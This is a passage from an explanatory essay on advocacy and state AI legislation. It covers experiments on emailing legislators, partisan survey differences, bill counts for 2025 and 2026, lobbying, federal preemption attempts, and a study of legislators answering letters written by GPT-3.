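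The setting of a conversation may matter as well. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment in which lobbyists won legislators' public support when they took the legislators' staff to dinner, but not when they met the staff in the capitol. In another experiment, a phone call from an interest group's staff had no effect on legislators' support for its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents had an effect.

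Scott and colleagues ran a much longer campaign, sending up to 75 emails to each of 3,034 offices of state legislators on health committees between March 2020 and March 2021. Another 1,016 similar offices received none. Each email came from a researcher, who offered to answer questions and linked to a short summary of evidence on a current problem. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges with a policymaker or aide, such as a request for a meeting.

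The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who received the emails used such language in 24 percent more posts (confidence interval 4 to 48 percent). They averaged 1.59 of these posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group. The difference is about one extra post for every four offices, which together received up to 300 emails.

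This is evidence that outreach can change what legislators say in public. But the search counted words, and a post can use the language of research to make a false claim or defend a position the legislator already held. The control group received nothing, so the effect could come from the summaries, the personal contact or the regular reminders. The pandemic also gave legislators unusual reasons to talk about research.

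The results from Camp's lobbyists and Scott's researchers are compatible because they concern different kinds of action. Quoting a statistic is easy for a legislator, while cosponsoring a bill means taking a side that party leaders, donors and voters can see. A message may be enough to get a legislator to quote a statistic but too weak to get one to cosponsor a bill.

Timing is another reason Camp's results don't prove that attention is worthless. The lobbyists approached legislators after the bills had been drafted, and Camp and colleagues note that lobbying may have more influence earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects and writing provisions. Schiff and Schiff were interested in that earlier stage. If one committee chair had read about Robert Williams and then drafted a bill on facial recognition, the email would have had a large effect on policy, but the results would have shown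 only one engaged office among thousands.

Researchers have to follow legislators from the first contact to the text of their bills to detect effects of that kind. *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, an entry in a trial registry, describes a plan to do this in 30 state legislatures. The researchers would assign the legislatures at random, compare how often and how well policymakers engage with scientists, and track the use of research throughout policymaking.

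## What can advocates on AI policy take from it now?

In their LSE summary, Schiff and Schiff draw three lessons for advocates. Different groups of legislators need different approaches. Stories matter alongside facts and arguments, whether an advocate wants to speed AI up or slow it down. Both economic and ethical arguments can win attention from legislators in either party.

The experiment behind this advice took place when the debate over AI policy had barely begun. States have since passed hundreds of laws on AI, interest groups have hired lobbyists in state capitals, and anyone can now use software to write a personal letter to every legislator in the country.

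### Who needs the information, and who reads it?

The advice to vary the approach creates a dilemma. Legislatures with little capacity engaged least, but Schiff and Schiff argue that they may need information most. Members without staff may have the least time to read an explanation of AI, even if they need it more than their colleagues elsewhere.

Schiff and Schiff cite the higher engagement from legislators in states that had not yet legislated on AI as support for this. The finding suggests newcomers to the subject want help, but a state without an AI law does not necessarily lack capacity, and Idaho passed one in 2019 with a part-time legislature.

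The dilemma matters little for email alone, because writing to another thousand offices is almost free, but it matters more for follow-up calls and visits. An organisation that follows up only with the offices that clicked will spend most of its time on legislatures that already have staff. It could reserve some visits for low-capacity states regardless of click rates, though the experiment did not test whether that would work.

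Few states are still new to AI legislation. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 46 states that enacted AI laws in 2025 alone, whereas only twelve had passed a measure specifically about AI by the end of 2021. The closest equivalents today may be newly elected legislators, or states with no law on a particular use of AI, but it is a guess that they would engage more than others.

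### What unites the parties and what divides them?

In the experiment, ethical messages engaged legislators from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues also studied what legislators thought and how they voted. In their follow-up survey of 129 offices, the parties gave similar answers to general questions but differed on questions about a specific government power or a contentious use of AI.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
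|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and nobody from California or Texas. If all of them answered, the 95 percent confidence interval for the party gap in concern about social and ethical risks runs from 10 points higher among Republicans to 22 points higher among Democrats. The gap on police use is much clearer, at between 16 and 50 points.

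The researchers' case studies follow a similar pattern. Transparency won support from both parties, as with Idaho's law and Illinois's 2019 law, while racial bias divided them. Illinois's 2021 bill on reporting applicants' race lost some Republican votes, although it had no enforcement provisions and a Republican colleague had described it as "dipping our toe in the water".

Colorado legislators split along party lines over a bill on insurance, and their dispute was mainly about whether insurers discriminated by race and whether AI made this worse. In the state's 2022 debate on facial recognition, racial discrimination was one concern among several. Some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

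Jacobson and colleagues call attaching AI to whichever policy area has the friendliest politics "subsystem shopping." Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate was not only about policing. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had objected to the bill on risk assessment. This suggests that a case from a state's own experience can sway opponents, though one hearing is weak evidence.

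The researchers conclude that there is now less room for bipartisan action. AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better coordinated, and proposals moved from disclosure to tougher rules. Some of the early agreement may also have been shallow, with Republicans accepting disclosure to head off stricter regulation and Democrats accepting it as a first step. However, the four case studies cover only bills that passed, and they end in 2022. For later years, the researchers rely on other evidence, such as opinion polls and changes in federal policy.

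### Would Robert Williams's story still work?

An advocate can use the arrest of Williams, who is Black, to argue that face matching may misidentify Black people more often than others, that police may trust a match the suspect cannot examine, or simply that a computer's mistake may put an innocent person in a cell.

The case studies suggest that Republicans would accept the points about secrecy and error more readily than the one about race. But all three points concern police use of AI, and only 18 percent of the Republicans surveyed thought the risks of that use outweighed the benefits. The story may therefore attract readers in both parties but win votes mainly in one. This is an inference, because the experiment did not compare different versions of the story or track how legislators voted.

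Leaving race out can also weaken a bill's protections against discrimination. Supporters of Idaho's bill won a unanimous vote after they gave up the requirement that the tools be free from bias. An advocate whose main aim is to prevent discrimination might prefer a narrow majority for a law that does so. Mentioning bias also doesn't always drive Republicans away. In Colorado, academics testified about bias in facial recognition, and the bill still won Republican votes.

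### Does it help to get the public talking?

Advocates could also try to reach policymakers through public discussion. Schiff's Twitter study gives some idea of how closely Congress follows the public. When the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent 22 percent more tweets about AI than in an average week. The increase was 20 percent for the economic side, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, but the last two were not statistically significant.

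Schiff's result is good reason to doubt that the public has special influence on ethical questions. It is weaker evidence that the public has less influence on ethical questions than on economic ones, because the p-value of .149 for ethics implies a confidence interval from about 5 percent fewer tweets to 31 percent more. That range includes the 20 percent increase estimated for economic questions.

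Congress also took up AI ethics without much prompting from the public. The share of its AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half between 2017 and 2019, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Academics, campaign groups or the press may have had more influence. For an advocate concerned with ethics, direct contact with policymakers therefore looks more promising than a social media campaign. But people who tweet about AI are not typical voters, and state legislators may respond to the public differently from Congress.

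### What do states legislate on now?

State legislators now introduce far more AI bills than they did around 2021. MultiState counted 634 in 2024 and about twice as many in 2025. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine, an advocacy group for startups, puts the 2026 total above 1,500.

Many state AI bills would not regulate anything. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 on AI, and sorted them by purpose using a language model with human checks. They classed 61.7 percent as regulatory and a quarter as purely procedural, such as bills that set up a task force or order a report. The remaining 13 percent or so promote AI.

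The bills that pass tend to be narrow. Of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counts for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Babwah Brennen counts another 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026 and describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination.

Laws on companion chatbots spread instead, with six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacting these or similar laws in those six months. The parties still differ on details such age verification, and 31 percent of AI laws had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32 percent in 2025. Even so, the narrowing that Jacobson and colleagues describe does not apply to every topic. An Illinois bill requiring independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models passed almost unanimously, according to ABC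 News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Stories probably helped the chatbot laws pass. Hayden (2026) argues in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and 16-year-old Adam Raine, strengthened the push for legislation. Like Williams's case, these lawsuits attach a general risk to a named person. But both parties already want to protect children, so the laws might have passed even with less vivid examples.

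The experiment also did not test a prominent argument of 2026, that AI could contribute to catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. The Illinois bill and earlier laws in California and New York address these risks, but the experiment's ethical emails concerned social harms such as wrongful arrest. Legislators might find warnings of catastrophe compelling or far-fetched.

### Lobbyists and the federal government

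A think tank that writes to legislators today has more competition. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, reports that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which campaign for AI safety laws, both registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026.

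Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, days before he introduced a safety bill that the group supported. The group also commissioned a poll and used the results in mass text messages to voters. The timing does not show that the donation led to the bill, and both groups say they work with both parties. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill but plans to bring it back.

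Technology companies lobby too. Their trade association, CCIA, wants a national approach. It argues that inconsistent state rules raise costs and create legal uncertainty (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

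The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cover the main steps in 2026.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Republican senators propose a moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate rejected it |
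| December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to challenge state laws and threatens to withhold broadband money | Colorado rewrote its main AI law before any court ruled on suits from the Justice Department and the company xAI |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft proposes a three-year override | One sponsor now wants stronger state laws to survive |
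| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's | The commission asked for public comment |

If Congress overrides state laws, advocates will have to persuade federal legislators, whom Schiff and Schiff did not study. If it sets only a minimum standard, state legislators can still pass stricter laws. The dispute has also united some state legislators across party lines. Nearly 300 signed a letter against a federal override, according to Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation* (2025), and Fiefia defends the states' role even though the president is from his own party. An appeal to states' rights might therefore engage Republicans who would ignore one about bias, but the 2021 emails did not appeal to states' rights.

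### What does AI-written mail do to email?

Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer emails written by AI. They sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that they gave the model a student's letter as a sample.

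Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that legislators were more likely to answer GPT-3's letters on education, but more likely to answer students' letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Kreps and Kriner concluded that legislators largely could not tell the two apart. Replies are an imperfect test of that, since an office may send a standard answer to a letter it suspects is fake. But detection has probably become harder, because current models are far stronger than GPT-3.

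Susan Lerner of the campaign group Common Cause New York told Gothamist that politicians might come to trust email less and rely more on meeting people. This is plausible, because Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2026) found some evidence in *Disagreement driven disengagement?* that local policymakers are more willing to respond on channels they think their supporters use. If they start to associate email with automated campaigns, they may neglect it. Citizens may also become less inclined to write to their representatives once they learn about AI-written mail, and *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out a plan to test this.

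The think tank in the 2021 experiment wrote in its own name, so it did not need to pass as a constituent. A recognised sender might stand out among letters of doubtful origin. But AI makes it easy to produce both moving stories and fact sheets, and an office that receives dozens of each has less reason to click on any one of them.

It is therefore reasonable to infer that a story or fact sheet adds less to an email now than it did in 2021. The opposite is also possible, because legislators who must vote on AI bills have more use for information than they did when the subject was new. The base rate may also have changed, which would alter the relative increase even if the number of extra clicks stayed the same.

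Advocates can rely less on email by using it to arrange live conversations, which are harder to fake. A legislator can question Robert Williams about his arrest at a hearing, or question the researcher behind the fact sheet at a webinar.
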